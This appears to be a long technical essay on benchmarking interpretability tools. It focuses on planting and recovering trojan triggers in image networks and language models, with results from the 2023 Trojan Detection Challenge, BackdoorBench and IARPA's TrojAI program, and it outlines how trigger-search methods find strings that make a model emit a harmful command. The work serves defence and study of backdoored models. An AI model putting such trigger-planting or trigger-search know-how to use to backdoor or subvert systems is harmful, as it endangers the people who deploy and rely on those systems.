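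Restricting an evaluation to what people can interpret removes the evidence that would show the restriction was failing. Evaluators who plant only triggers that people recognize will never learn how a tool handles other triggers, and if they keep only the latents that people can label, all the remaining ones will look meaningful. The relabeling experiment gives reason to think that this omits some of what image networks use. The omission may also grow as networks improve, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. They hope that developers will use their score to train more interpretable networks. That might work, but training units to look coherent to people could also shift the unreadable part of the computation into combinations of units, which the score does not cover.

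I think these arguments are more relevant to some evaluations than others, because people can oversee a network without understanding every feature in it. Suppose a tool recovers a faint pattern of static, and a program confirms that adding the pattern to almost any photograph makes the network output "airplane". An engineer who can't see the pattern still understands what it does and can refuse to deploy the network. In this case, the evaluator should score the recovery with a machine-facing test. A separate, human-facing test can check whether engineers draw the right conclusion from the tool's report, which they can do without recognizing the static.

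Other cases need both kinds of evaluation. If a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a pattern that no radiologist can see, a computed test can establish that the pattern affects the diagnosis. But the hospital also needs to know whether the pattern comes from the patient's lungs or from the brand of scanner. A tool that scores perfectly on recovering the pattern may not answer that question, and the people responsible for the patients still have to.

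## Which tools a benchmark can judge

Once an evaluator knows who will use a tool's output, the next step is to find a benchmark that tests the developers' claims about the tool. The usual scores make this hard. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can use SAEs, circuits and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior) all to control what a model outputs. But researchers usually score SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behavior they recover, and steering vectors on how much the behavior changes, so nobody can use these scores to rank the three methods.

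The trojan benchmark in the previous section covers only attribution and feature synthesis. Casper told Filan that other kinds of tool, such as those for editing or reverse-engineering a network, need benchmarks of their own. The table below sets out what each family would need, including two families not yet discussed. Weight scanners check a network's weights for signs of a trojan, and circuit discovery searches for a small set of components and connections that produces a particular behavior.

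| Family | Output | Claim about the network | Ground truth the evaluator needs | Does the check work for features without human meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each part of one input | These parts produced this output | An input with the decisive part in a known place | Yes, if the pattern has a location. Static spread over a whole image has none. |
| Feature synthesis | A new input that activates a unit or class | Patterns like this cause the behavior | A trigger that the evaluator planted | Yes, but a program has to compare the two patterns. |
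| Trigger inversion and weight scanners | A candidate trigger, or a verdict on whether there is a trojan | This network has a trojan, and this pattern sets it off | A collection of networks, some with trojans and some without | Yes. A program can try the candidate on new inputs. |
| Probes | A small classifier that reads a concept from activations | The activations contain information about the concept | Inputs labeled for the concept | Only if someone or something can supply the labels. |
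| SAEs | Latents and their activity on each input | The latents reconstruct the activations, affect the output and make sense to people | The original activations, the effects of interventions, and human judgments | Yes for reconstruction and effects, no for readability. |
| Circuit discovery | A small set of components and connections | This part of the network produces the behavior | The effects of removing or isolating the part, or a network with a known circuit | Yes. Nobody has to name the components. |
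| Automated labelers | A description in words | The description fits the inputs that activate the unit | The unit's recorded activity on new inputs | No, if no available description fits. |
| Model editing | A changed network | The edit changes one behavior and leaves others alone | Tests of both, before and after the edit | Yes, if a program can produce the relevant inputs. |
| Mechanistic estimates | A number, such as an average output | The network behaves this way on average | The average over a large sample of runs | Yes. The check compares two numbers. |

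Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five dimensions. An evaluator can compute four of them without asking anyone to understand a feature:

- whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behavior the identified parts account for
- whether the findings hold across random seeds, settings and rewordings
- whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior

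The fifth dimension is whether people can understand and use the explanation. Barez and colleagues accept that different methods will emphasize different dimensions, but they want strong methods to do well on all five. That standard is reasonable for a tool whose output people will read, but it would penalize a trigger scanner that feeds an automatic filter for not producing explanations people can use, which its developers never promised.

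### Where the match breaks down

A probe starts from a concept the researcher already has. To look for a bracket feature, for example, the researcher labels each token in a set of texts as inside or outside brackets, then fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$ is close to 1 for activations $\mathbf{h}$ from inside brackets and close to 0 for the rest. Fitting requires labels, so a probe can't reveal a feature nobody has thought of. But the labels don't have to come from human perception. An evaluator who adds static to half of a set of photographs knows which ones have it, and a probe trained on those labels may detect the static in the activations.

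*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that researchers have judged SAEs by the standards of probes. One evaluation it reviews used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even with little data or noisy labels. In another evaluation, which used 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in response to such results.

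In all these tasks the researcher supplies the concept, but an SAE is meant to produce a list of concepts the researcher did not supply. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts the SAE classifiers at a disadvantage. The negative results are therefore good evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but weak evidence about how well SAEs discover new ones.

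Their argument doesn't extend to features without human meaning. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, though it may be entirely familiar once revealed. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is might not know that it predicts clicks on a headline. They also define concepts through natural-language descriptions, so a latent that nobody can describe is a feature in their terms but not an interpretable one. Showing that SAEs discover unnamed features would require another kind of benchmark, such as the random planted directions that Korznikov and colleagues used.

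Attribution has a different limitation. Casper (2024) says in his thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, that these tools can't help diagnose a bug without data that trigger it, because they only explain decisions on specific examples. An evaluator can therefore test them only on inputs that already contain the feature. Casper told Filan that an engineer who has such inputs might do better to examine them directly. This argument is convincing for a smiley-face sticker, which anyone would notice, but much weaker for a trigger that people can't see, because examining the photograph would reveal nothing. Attribution could be more useful for these hidden triggers than for the visible patches researchers usually test it on, as long as someone has noticed the wrong output and the pattern occupies only part of the image.

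The trojan test may also be unfair to attribution tools for some uses. Casper mentioned legal accountability, where a rejected job applicant wants to know whether race influenced the decision. The input is already known in that case, so the tool doesn't need to find it.

A feature synthesis tool can give a true answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. Filan imagined a network trained mostly on photographs of dogs, plus a small share of pictures of his own grinning face, also labeled "dog". If a tool searches for an image that makes this network output "dog", the natural result is a dog, which would fail the benchmark because the planted trigger was the face. The tool's developers claimed only to find inputs that cause the output, but passing the benchmark requires finding inputs that cause it unexpectedly. Comparing the network with a clean copy, as Nicolson's competition entry did, brings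 what the tool finds closer to what the benchmark tests.

Automated labelers have the most basic problem, because they are prompted to name the concept that the activating texts share, even when there isn't one. If the feature responds to a pattern with no name, every answer in ordinary words is wrong, and an evaluator can't tell from a low score whether the labeler is poor or the task is impossible. The evaluator could allow "no description found" as an answer and mix some nameless features with the ordinary ones. That would test whether the labeler invents labels, but not whether it can describe the nameless features. A wider vocabulary sometimes helps, as it did with the entropy latents.

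### What RobustBench can and can't show

RobustBench, one of the benchmarks Casper and colleagues refer readers to, tests networks on imperceptible patterns. But it evaluates the networks themselves and uses no interpretability tools.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, rank image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, this is

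$$\text{Robust accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The subscript $p$ determines how to measure size. With $p=\infty$ the limit applies to each pixel separately, and with $p=2$ it applies to the total change. The per-pixel limit is 8/255 for the small CIFAR photographs and 4/255 for ImageNet.

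Nobody can try every perturbation, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs on the images that are still classified correctly after the previous ones. The share of images classified correctly at the end is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused errors on some of them. RobustBench excludes networks that behave randomly, give attackers no gradient or run an optimization loop on each input, because these designs often defeat standard attacks without making the network much more robust.

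The RobustBench leaderboard seems to get fairly few updates now. As of late August 2025, the last change to its code was on March 31, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models across four tracks, and the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2018 to 2024. The best of those 98 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from 66.56% for the leader in 2021. Researchers, including Bunzel, still use RobustBench as a source of models.

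Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The top CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unperturbed images right, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model. On average, models on that track are 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design or, for more than half of them, a similar one. If an evaluator scored interpretability tools by robust accuracy, a tool that led engineers to discard useful but fragile features would therefore look good, and the loss would appear only in accuracy on unperturbed images.

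RobustBench could still test two claims about a tool. If the tool's developers say its output helps engineers make networks more robust, an evaluator can measure robust accuracy before and after engineers use it, and compare the gain with what they achieve by putting the same effort into ordinary adversarial training. If the developers say it exposes weaknesses, an evaluator can use its output to design a new attack and see how far that lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench already accepts outside attacks and records the lowest accuracy that any of them achieves. However, a tool could be very informative about a network and still lower this figure by almost nothing, because there may be little room to improve. For the 2021 leader, AutoAttack alone gave 66.58%, and adding another attack lowered this by only 0.02 points.

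A high score does not show that a network's features have become human-interpretable. It's tempting to assume otherwise, since adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that people can't see, and RobustBench's website lists interpretability among the applications of this kind of robustness. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested a closely related assumption, that robust networks sort images as people do. They took two robust classifiers, $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$, and two classes, $A$ and $B$, such as golden retriever and race car. They then searched an image generator's inputs for a picture $x$ that minimized

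$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

This loss is low only if one classifier is confident that the picture shows a retriever and the other is confident that it shows a race car. The study used four classifiers to make 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two classes for some of them.

On pictures designed to make two of four classifiers disagree, each classifier's label matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average about 50% because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two competing classifiers, so the informative result is that none matched people's choices much more often than its rivals did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 RobustBench models that hadn't been used to make the pictures. These agreed with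 participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are unusual, and the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. Still, a network can rank near the top of RobustBench and divide up images differently from people.

Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is even less adequate as a measure of explanation.

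### Tools that fix a fault without describing it

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection programs recognize AutoAttack's altered CIFAR images almost perfectly at the 8/255 limit. A company could use one to block attacks without anyone learning what the perturbations contain or why they work. Researchers disagree about whether methods that flag or remove a fault without describing it count as interpretability.

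On the narrow view, a tool has to produce an explanation that people can follow. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterizes a system's computations "in human-understandable terms". Casper, a coauthor, made a similar distinction when he told Filan that discovering a trojan is an interpretability problem and removing it is a robustness problem.

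On the broad view, a tool's value depends on whether it helps engineers find and fix problems. The same survey calls most current interpretability research unproductive and asks for more work on diagnostics, debugging and benchmarks. Casper told Filan that he wanted "a toolbox, not a silver bullet", and recommended latent adversarial training as one of the tools. In his simplified example, a network contains a neuron that recognizes a rare trigger and sets off harmful behavior. An interpretability tool would help an engineer find the neuron. Latent adversarial training instead searches for changes to the internal activations that produce the harmful behavior, which might include switching on that neuron, and trains the network to behave well despite them. This may remove the fault without anyone learning what the trigger was.

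Filan objected that almost any output is appropriate in some situation, so the internal change that produces an alarming output might represent a trigger or a legitimate reason for that output. Training the network to ignore both would damage it, and telling them apart seems to require some understanding of what the activations mean. Casper agreed this was a good point. He replied that people can often recognize bad behavior when they see it but can't check every output of a deployed system, so it still helps to train the network to be more robust. He also conceded that a large toolbox takes a lot of resources if nobody knows which tools work.

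Some adversarial methods fall between the two views. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues generated images that fool a classifier, used them to guess which features the network wrongly associates with a class, and tested each guess by pasting a natural image of the feature into another photograph. A person has to interpret the generated image to make the guess. If no one could interpret it, a program could paste in the generated pattern itself, and the result would still show that the pattern causes the network's error.

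For evaluation, the most useful way to divide tools is by whether their output includes a claim about the network that a test could show to be false. A recovered patch of static meets this condition. So does a scanner's verdict that a network contains a trojan, although it gives very little detail. The detector of altered images doesn't meet it because its verdicts are about the images. Latent adversarial training doesn't either, because it produces only a different network. Mechanistic estimates do meet it, although the Alignment Research Center, which develops them, has said its approach may not be "interpretability".

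This distinction doesn't rank the methods by value. If a company only wants a network without trojans, latent adversarial training is a legitimate alternative to a scanner followed by retraining. The evaluator can compare how often the trigger still works afterward and how much each method reduces accuracy on clean inputs. But even if latent adversarial training performs better, the company still can't say what was wrong with the network, and it shouldn't report the result as progress in explaining networks.

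### Three claims about one SAE

A single tool may need several benchmarks. Suppose developers train an SAE on one layer of a language model and say it reconstructs the layer's activity, finds the units the model uses and makes those units readable. The numbers in this example are invented, but Barez and colleagues recommend the formulas.

To test reconstruction, the evaluator replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's version and measures the model's loss, or average prediction error, on new text. Loss recovery compares this with the loss after wiping out the layer's activity altogether:

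$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If a model's loss is 3.00 originally, 3.25 with the SAE's reconstruction and 8.00 with the activations set to zero, the SAE's loss recovery (LR) score is 0.95. If the evaluator instead replaces the activations with their average and the loss rises only to 5.00, LR falls to 0.875, even though neither the SAE nor the model has changed. An LR score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the baseline.

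Good reconstruction doesn't establish that the individual latents matter to the model. An SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well and still miss nearly all the directions that produced them, as Korznikov and colleagues found. To test the second claim, the evaluator picks a behavior, such as closing brackets correctly, and removes the latents that supposedly produce it. The necessity score is the share of performance lost:

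$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without the latents}}{\text{performance with them}}$$

If removing the chosen latents lowers accuracy from 90% to 27%, their necessity is 0.70. Removing the same number of randomly chosen latents might lower accuracy only to 85.5%, a necessity of 0.05. The evidence is the difference between the two scores. The evaluator should subtract only the chosen latents' contribution from the original activations, because also switching to the full reconstruction would mix the SAE's reconstruction error into the result.

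Only readability has to be tested with people. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict the model's behavior on new inputs when they have the explanation. If people are right 75% of the time with the latents' descriptions and 60% without them, the gain is 15 percentage points.

A latent can pass either test and fail the other. Some of the entropy latents would pass a suitable removal test but fail the readability test. The "trainers" latent was easy to read, though it came from a random network, which had learned nothing. Averaging the scores would hide both problems. If the SAE's only user is a program that monitors the latents for unusual activity, the evaluator can leave out the readability test. The developers should then stop advertising the latents as readable.

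## Planting a trigger and testing whether a tool recovers it

Casper and colleagues planted emojis, forks and textures because people had to recognize them. When a program checks the tool's answers instead, the trigger can be faint static, a slight warp of the whole photograph or a string of random letters.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a tool can find static in an image classifier. The procedure would be as follows:

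1. Choose a function $F$ that adds the same faint static to any photograph, and a target class $y_t$, such as "airplane".
2. Add the static to a small share of the training photographs, label those "airplane", and train several networks on the result. Train several more on unaltered photographs.
3. Confirm that the trojan works and that accuracy on ordinary photographs has barely changed.
4. Run the tool on all the networks without revealing which ones contain the trojan.
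5. Score the output with a program.

The usual measure of whether a trojan works is the attack success rate (ASR). For $n$ test photographs $x_i$ from other classes and a network $f$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(F(x_i)) = y_t\big]$$

The evaluator should compute this for the clean networks too. If the static already makes them output "airplane", the association was there without planting.

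The evaluator also has to decide what information to give the tool. Revealing the target class makes the search much easier, but a hospital checking a downloaded network would not have that information.

Many tools for this task use trigger inversion, which means searching for an input pattern that sets off a suspected trojan. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, describe the standard version, from a tool called Neural Cleanse:

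$$\min_{m,\,t}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y_t\big) + r$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $t$ holds the replacement values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $L$ is low when the network outputs the target class, and $r$ penalizes properties that a trigger is unlikely to have, such as a mask covering most of the image. In effect, the tool searches for a small patch that makes the network classify every photograph as "airplane".

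A trigger that warps the photograph or changes its style does not fit this formula, because it alters nearly every pixel, and differently in each image. Wang and colleagues' own tool, FeatureRE, trains a second network to find a transformation of the whole image that changes each photograph only slightly but always pushes certain late-layer activations to about the same values. If the transformation produces the target class more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a trojan. It was right 93% of the time on average, across four image collections and seven kinds of attack. Both tools depend on assumptions about what triggers look like, so a benchmark with only sticker triggers would make Neural Cleanse look better than it is.

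### Three possible scores

An evaluator can score whether the tool correctly detects a trigger in each network, how closely its candidate trigger resembles the planted one, or how the candidate affects the network. These scores can differ greatly for the same tool.

| Score | What it measures | What a high-scoring tool may have failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Whether trojaned networks get higher suspicion scores than clean ones | Find any trigger |
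| Similarity | How closely the candidate resembles the planted trigger | Find an input that works |
| Success in producing the behavior | How reliably the candidate produces the target output | Find the planted trigger |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. With $n_T$ trojaned networks scoring $s_i$ and $n_C$ clean ones scoring $s_j$,

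$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_T n_C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_C}\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, many evaluators also report cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Similarity is harder to define for patterns without human meaning. Two patches of static may differ at every pixel and still have the same effect on the network. For text, evaluators can at least count shared words, as a public contest did in 2023.

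### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma et al., 2024) analyzes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organizers trained 1,000 trojans into each of the challenge's Pythia language models, with ten different triggers for each of 100 target strings. For example, a harmless-looking phrase about nature and culture might make the model output a command that changes a computer's system settings.

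Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets as training examples. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Each entry could use at most two days of computing on an A100, a data-center chip.

The organizers used two scores, both of which depend on BLEU, a standard measure of how far two texts overlap. BLEU counts the words and the sequences of up to four words that the texts share, and lowers the score of a text that is too short. It runs from 0 to 1. For one target, let $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ be the ten planted triggers and $S$ the set of submitted guesses. Recall pairs each planted trigger with the guess that matches it best:

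$$\text{Recall} = \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_{10}}{10}, \qquad b_k = \max_{s\in S}\,\text{BLEU}(s,p_k)$$

The overall recall is the average across targets. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the guesses work. The evaluator gives the model guess number $i$, lets it generate a text $G_i$ of the same length as the target $T_i$, and compares the two:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i)$$

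where $N$ is the number of guesses. The final ranking used the average of recall and REASR. Maloyan and colleagues report the following results, to which the last column adds that average.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.22 |
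| GCG, as modified by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.58 |

All of these methods search for a text that makes the target more likely, and most use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The winning entry produced the targets almost perfectly. Most participants got REASR close to 1, and even simple evolutionary searches that did not use the weights could find working triggers.

BLEU gives partial credit for short phrases that two sentences happen to share, so a recall of 0.167 doesn't mean the winners recovered a sixth of the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that sentences sampled at random from text resembling the disclosed triggers would get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. The winning entry therefore did no better than random sentences at identifying the planted triggers, and the other five methods did worse. The winning entry's average of 0.58 overstates how well it recovered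 triggers, because nearly 0.5 of that comes from REASR and random sentences could have supplied the rest.

The winners also adapted their output to the scoring rule. They could submit 20 guesses for each target and only the best match counted, so they removed guesses that were too similar to one another. Varied guesses have more chances to share a phrase with a planted trigger, but removing the similar ones doesn't help an engineer learn anything more about the model.

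Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the same competition data and reports about the same figures, with a baseline of 0.14. He suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Whether an unplanted trigger is a true finding

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Training has to make ten of them produce a given target and leaves the model's response to nearly all the others unchecked. Many of these unplanted strings evidently produce the target too, and some do it better. When researchers started a search at a planted trigger, they could easily find a more effective string nearby. The organizers tried to prevent this in the models for the final phase, but their attempt only made the search take longer.

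The benchmark therefore penalized tools for searching well, because a tool that looks for the most effective input can move past a planted trigger to more effective inputs nearby. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other search objectives to single out the planted triggers, but none worked.

Whether the unplanted string is a true finding depends on what the tool's developers claim. If they claim that it makes the model write a dangerous command, anyone can confirm this by running the model, and an engineer deciding whether to deploy the model should take the result seriously. But it would be false to claim that an attacker planted the string, and a security team that blocked it would leave the attacker's actual trigger working.

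The claim that the model contains a trojan needs more evidence, because a long enough search might make a clean model produce the same command. The evaluator should also run the tool on clean copies with the same computing budget. Only a clear difference in how often or how quickly the search succeeds would count as evidence of a trojan.

Maloyan and colleagues describe two checks that a competing team proposed for the planting. One starts a search at the planted trigger and measures how much nearby strings improve on it. The other starts from random strings and measures how often, or how soon, the search finds a string that works. An evaluator can run both before testing any tool. If thousands of unplanted strings work as well as the planted one, the evaluator can learn little about the tool from low recall.

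Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, try to separate planted triggers from other effective strings by altering them slightly. They change the case of the letters or insert special characters, and expect a planted trigger to keep working while an accidental one fails. For $P$ alterations tried in $C$ contexts, they find the response $r$ that occurs most often and compute

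$$\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{freq}(r)}{P \times C}$$

If ten alterations, each tried in three contexts, gave the same response in 24 of the 30 trials, the fraction would be 0.8. The model's trojan score is the highest fraction among all candidates.

Bhasin and colleagues also add harmless phrases such as "Be concise" after the candidate trigger, but they give conflicting accounts of what should happen. In their overview, planted triggers still work after the addition, while accidental ones stop working. In their detailed procedure, a large change in the response counts as evidence that the trigger was planted. An evaluator would have to find out which account is correct, using models with known triggers, before relying on this part of the test.

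For most purposes, the evaluator should report recall and REASR separately, each with a baseline. The baseline for recall is the score of random sentences, and for REASR it is the tool's success on clean models. Averaging the two metrics hides the most useful result of the 2023 contest, that a tool can be excellent at producing a behavior without helping to identify its planted cause.

### Ready-made imperceptible triggers

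Evaluators who don't want to design their own triggers can use BackdoorBench, a security benchmark that Casper and colleagues refer readers to. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe a version with 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They tested these on four network designs and four image datasets, with five proportions of poisoned training data, for a total of 11,492 attack-defense pairings. They classify the triggers as invisible in 12 of the attacks and visible in the other eight.

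The benchmark was built for defenses, though, and most defenses do not identify the trigger. Some remove suspicious images from the training data, others prune or retrain the network, and others reject suspicious inputs. Wu and colleagues list only one of the 32, Neural Cleanse, as identifying the trigger. A high rank on the leaderboard therefore usually means a method stopped the trojan from working. To evaluate an interpretability tool, it makes more sense to download the trojaned networks from the project's website, run the tool on them and on clean networks, and compute the scores described above.

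The 2024 version adds 12 attacks and 23 defenses to the original. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which new methods quickly defeat older ones. A tool that handles all 20 attacks could still fail on a newer one, so an evaluator should also include recent attacks.

### Results from the TrojAI program

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a longer series of tests in its TrojAI program, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on networks the teams had not seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists results for trigger inversion from three teams in 17 rounds.

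| Type of network | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Language tasks, such as rating sentiment or answering questions | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error) | 2 | 1.00 in both | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.71 |
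| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results are good for a difficult task, but they probably overstate how well the approach works. The program had 26 rounds, and Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of them. Results also varied a lot between teams. In one image round, the best team reached 0.93 and another only 0.61. In an earlier round, one team's detector ranked networks better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but it assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong answers. Its cross-entropy was therefore 6.19, whereas answering "50%" for every network would have given 0.69.

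Some of the best scores come from methods that do not recover a trigger. In the reinforcement learning rounds, the detector measured how much small changes in an agent's observations affected its outputs, then used a trained classifier to flag suspicious patterns. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this is not explicit trigger inversion.

One of the two perfect results on large language models belongs to BAIT, which searches for the target text. Once the first word of a planted target appears, a trojaned model continues with the rest almost automatically. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word, places it after a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the next tokens are nearly certain whatever the prompt was. On 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, its average AUC was 0.98. Five methods that search for a trigger and a target together averaged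 0.61. They included GCG, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, which also appear in the results of the 2023 contest, where knowing the target evidently made the task much easier.

A detector can recognize trojaned models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, without identifying the trigger. Detection is enough for a company that will discard any suspicious model, but an investigator who needs the trigger will have to use something else.

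### Detectors that learn the benchmark

Many TrojAI detectors were trained on sets of clean and trojaned networks, so they could learn peculiarities of those sets. To find out how often this happened, the organizers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on networks from the other two. One team's third-round detector did well on networks from its own round but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors generalized better as the program went on. Some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on networks from the second round and reasonably well on those from the third.

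The organizers also compared results on the training networks, the test networks that determined the public ranking, and a set of held-out networks. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training networks and poorly on the other two sets, which is typical of overfitting. Scores on the test networks were not much better than on the held-out networks, so teams had not tuned their detectors to the ranking by submitting repeatedly.

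Evaluators who publish the networks in an interpretability benchmark should take the same precautions. A tool's developers may, without intending to cheat, adjust it until it finds a small set of known triggers, and the tool may then fail on new ones. Evaluators should hold back some networks that differ from the public ones in trigger type, architecture and training data, because a held-back set that resembles the public one won't show whether the tool works on other kinds of networks.

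### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training can give a network weaknesses that work like trojans. Researchers often call these natural trojans, although Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them. For example, a network that classifies satellite images might learn to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it.

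Natural trojans make it hard to interpret a false alarm. If a detector flags a clean network as trojaned, the evaluator counts an error, even though the detector may have found a real weakness. Reese and colleagues looked for such cases by selecting clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, such networks made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks.

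In some rounds, the clean networks that caused these false alarms had stronger adversarial training than the other clean networks. In one language round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors could also have made the same errors because they had trouble with an unfamiliar dataset.

A more direct test used networks that classify traffic signs. Reese and colleagues optimized patches to change the output of both clean and trojaned networks. Large patches nearly always worked, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. The planted triggers, which were small shapes on the sign itself, worked almost every time, but optimized patches of that size and position were much less reliable. A few worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks, and many of these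 had rediscovered a planted trigger. Excluding these rediscoveries, no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, and clean and trojaned networks looked about equally vulnerable.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the program's results. That conclusion is well supported for small patches on traffic signs, but it can't be assumed for text, where some unplanted triggers in the 2023 contest worked better than the planted ones.

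One patch also shows why a similarity score can be unfair. The planted trigger was a color filter over the image, and the recovered patch was a small shape on the sign. Both led the network to make the same substitution, so the patch would succeed if scored on behavior, but it would fail on similarity because it looked nothing like the filter.

One of the TrojAI teams built a tool called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. For two classes, such as two kinds of sign, it finds the smallest set of internal units whose activations can be swapped between images of the two classes to reverse the network's answers. It then does the same with ordinary images of one class and the same images with the recovered trigger added. If the two sets of units largely overlap, the trigger relies on the normal differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray labels it natural. Adding Ex-Ray to one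 existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%. Nobody has to recognize what the units represent, so the method could also be used on imperceptible triggers.

Evaluators can look for natural trojans without searching for a pattern at all, if they have other information about the images. Take images of one true class, and let $e(z)$ be the share that the network gets wrong when an attribute, such as cloud cover or time of day, has the value $z$. The effect of changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is

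$$\text{effect} = e(z) - e(z')$$

Reese and colleagues applied this to a satellite image classifier that was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, its error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from its rate at other times by more than 14 standard errors. They chose the time window with the largest difference, but that alone would hardly explain a difference this large. A bigger concern is that the formula measures cause and effect only if the attributes are independent of one another. If satellites photograph some regions at certain hours, the real cause could be the location.

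The question of natural trojans in large language models is still open. Reese and colleagues discuss them, but the only trojans they examined in language models were planted deliberately.

### Interpreting a trojan after finding it

The TrojAI organizers also tried to find out what a trojan looks like inside a network. In one experiment they used two question-answering networks, one clean and one with a trojan that responded to the word "playfully". For each network they trained 12 SAEs, one per layer, with 16,384 latents each. Many latents had recognizable themes, such as quantities or music.

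If some latents represented the trojan, they should be active in the poisoned network when a passage contains "playfully". To test this, the organizers recorded which latents were active on neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with and without the trigger. They measured the overlap between the two sets of active latents, $A$ and $B$, as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

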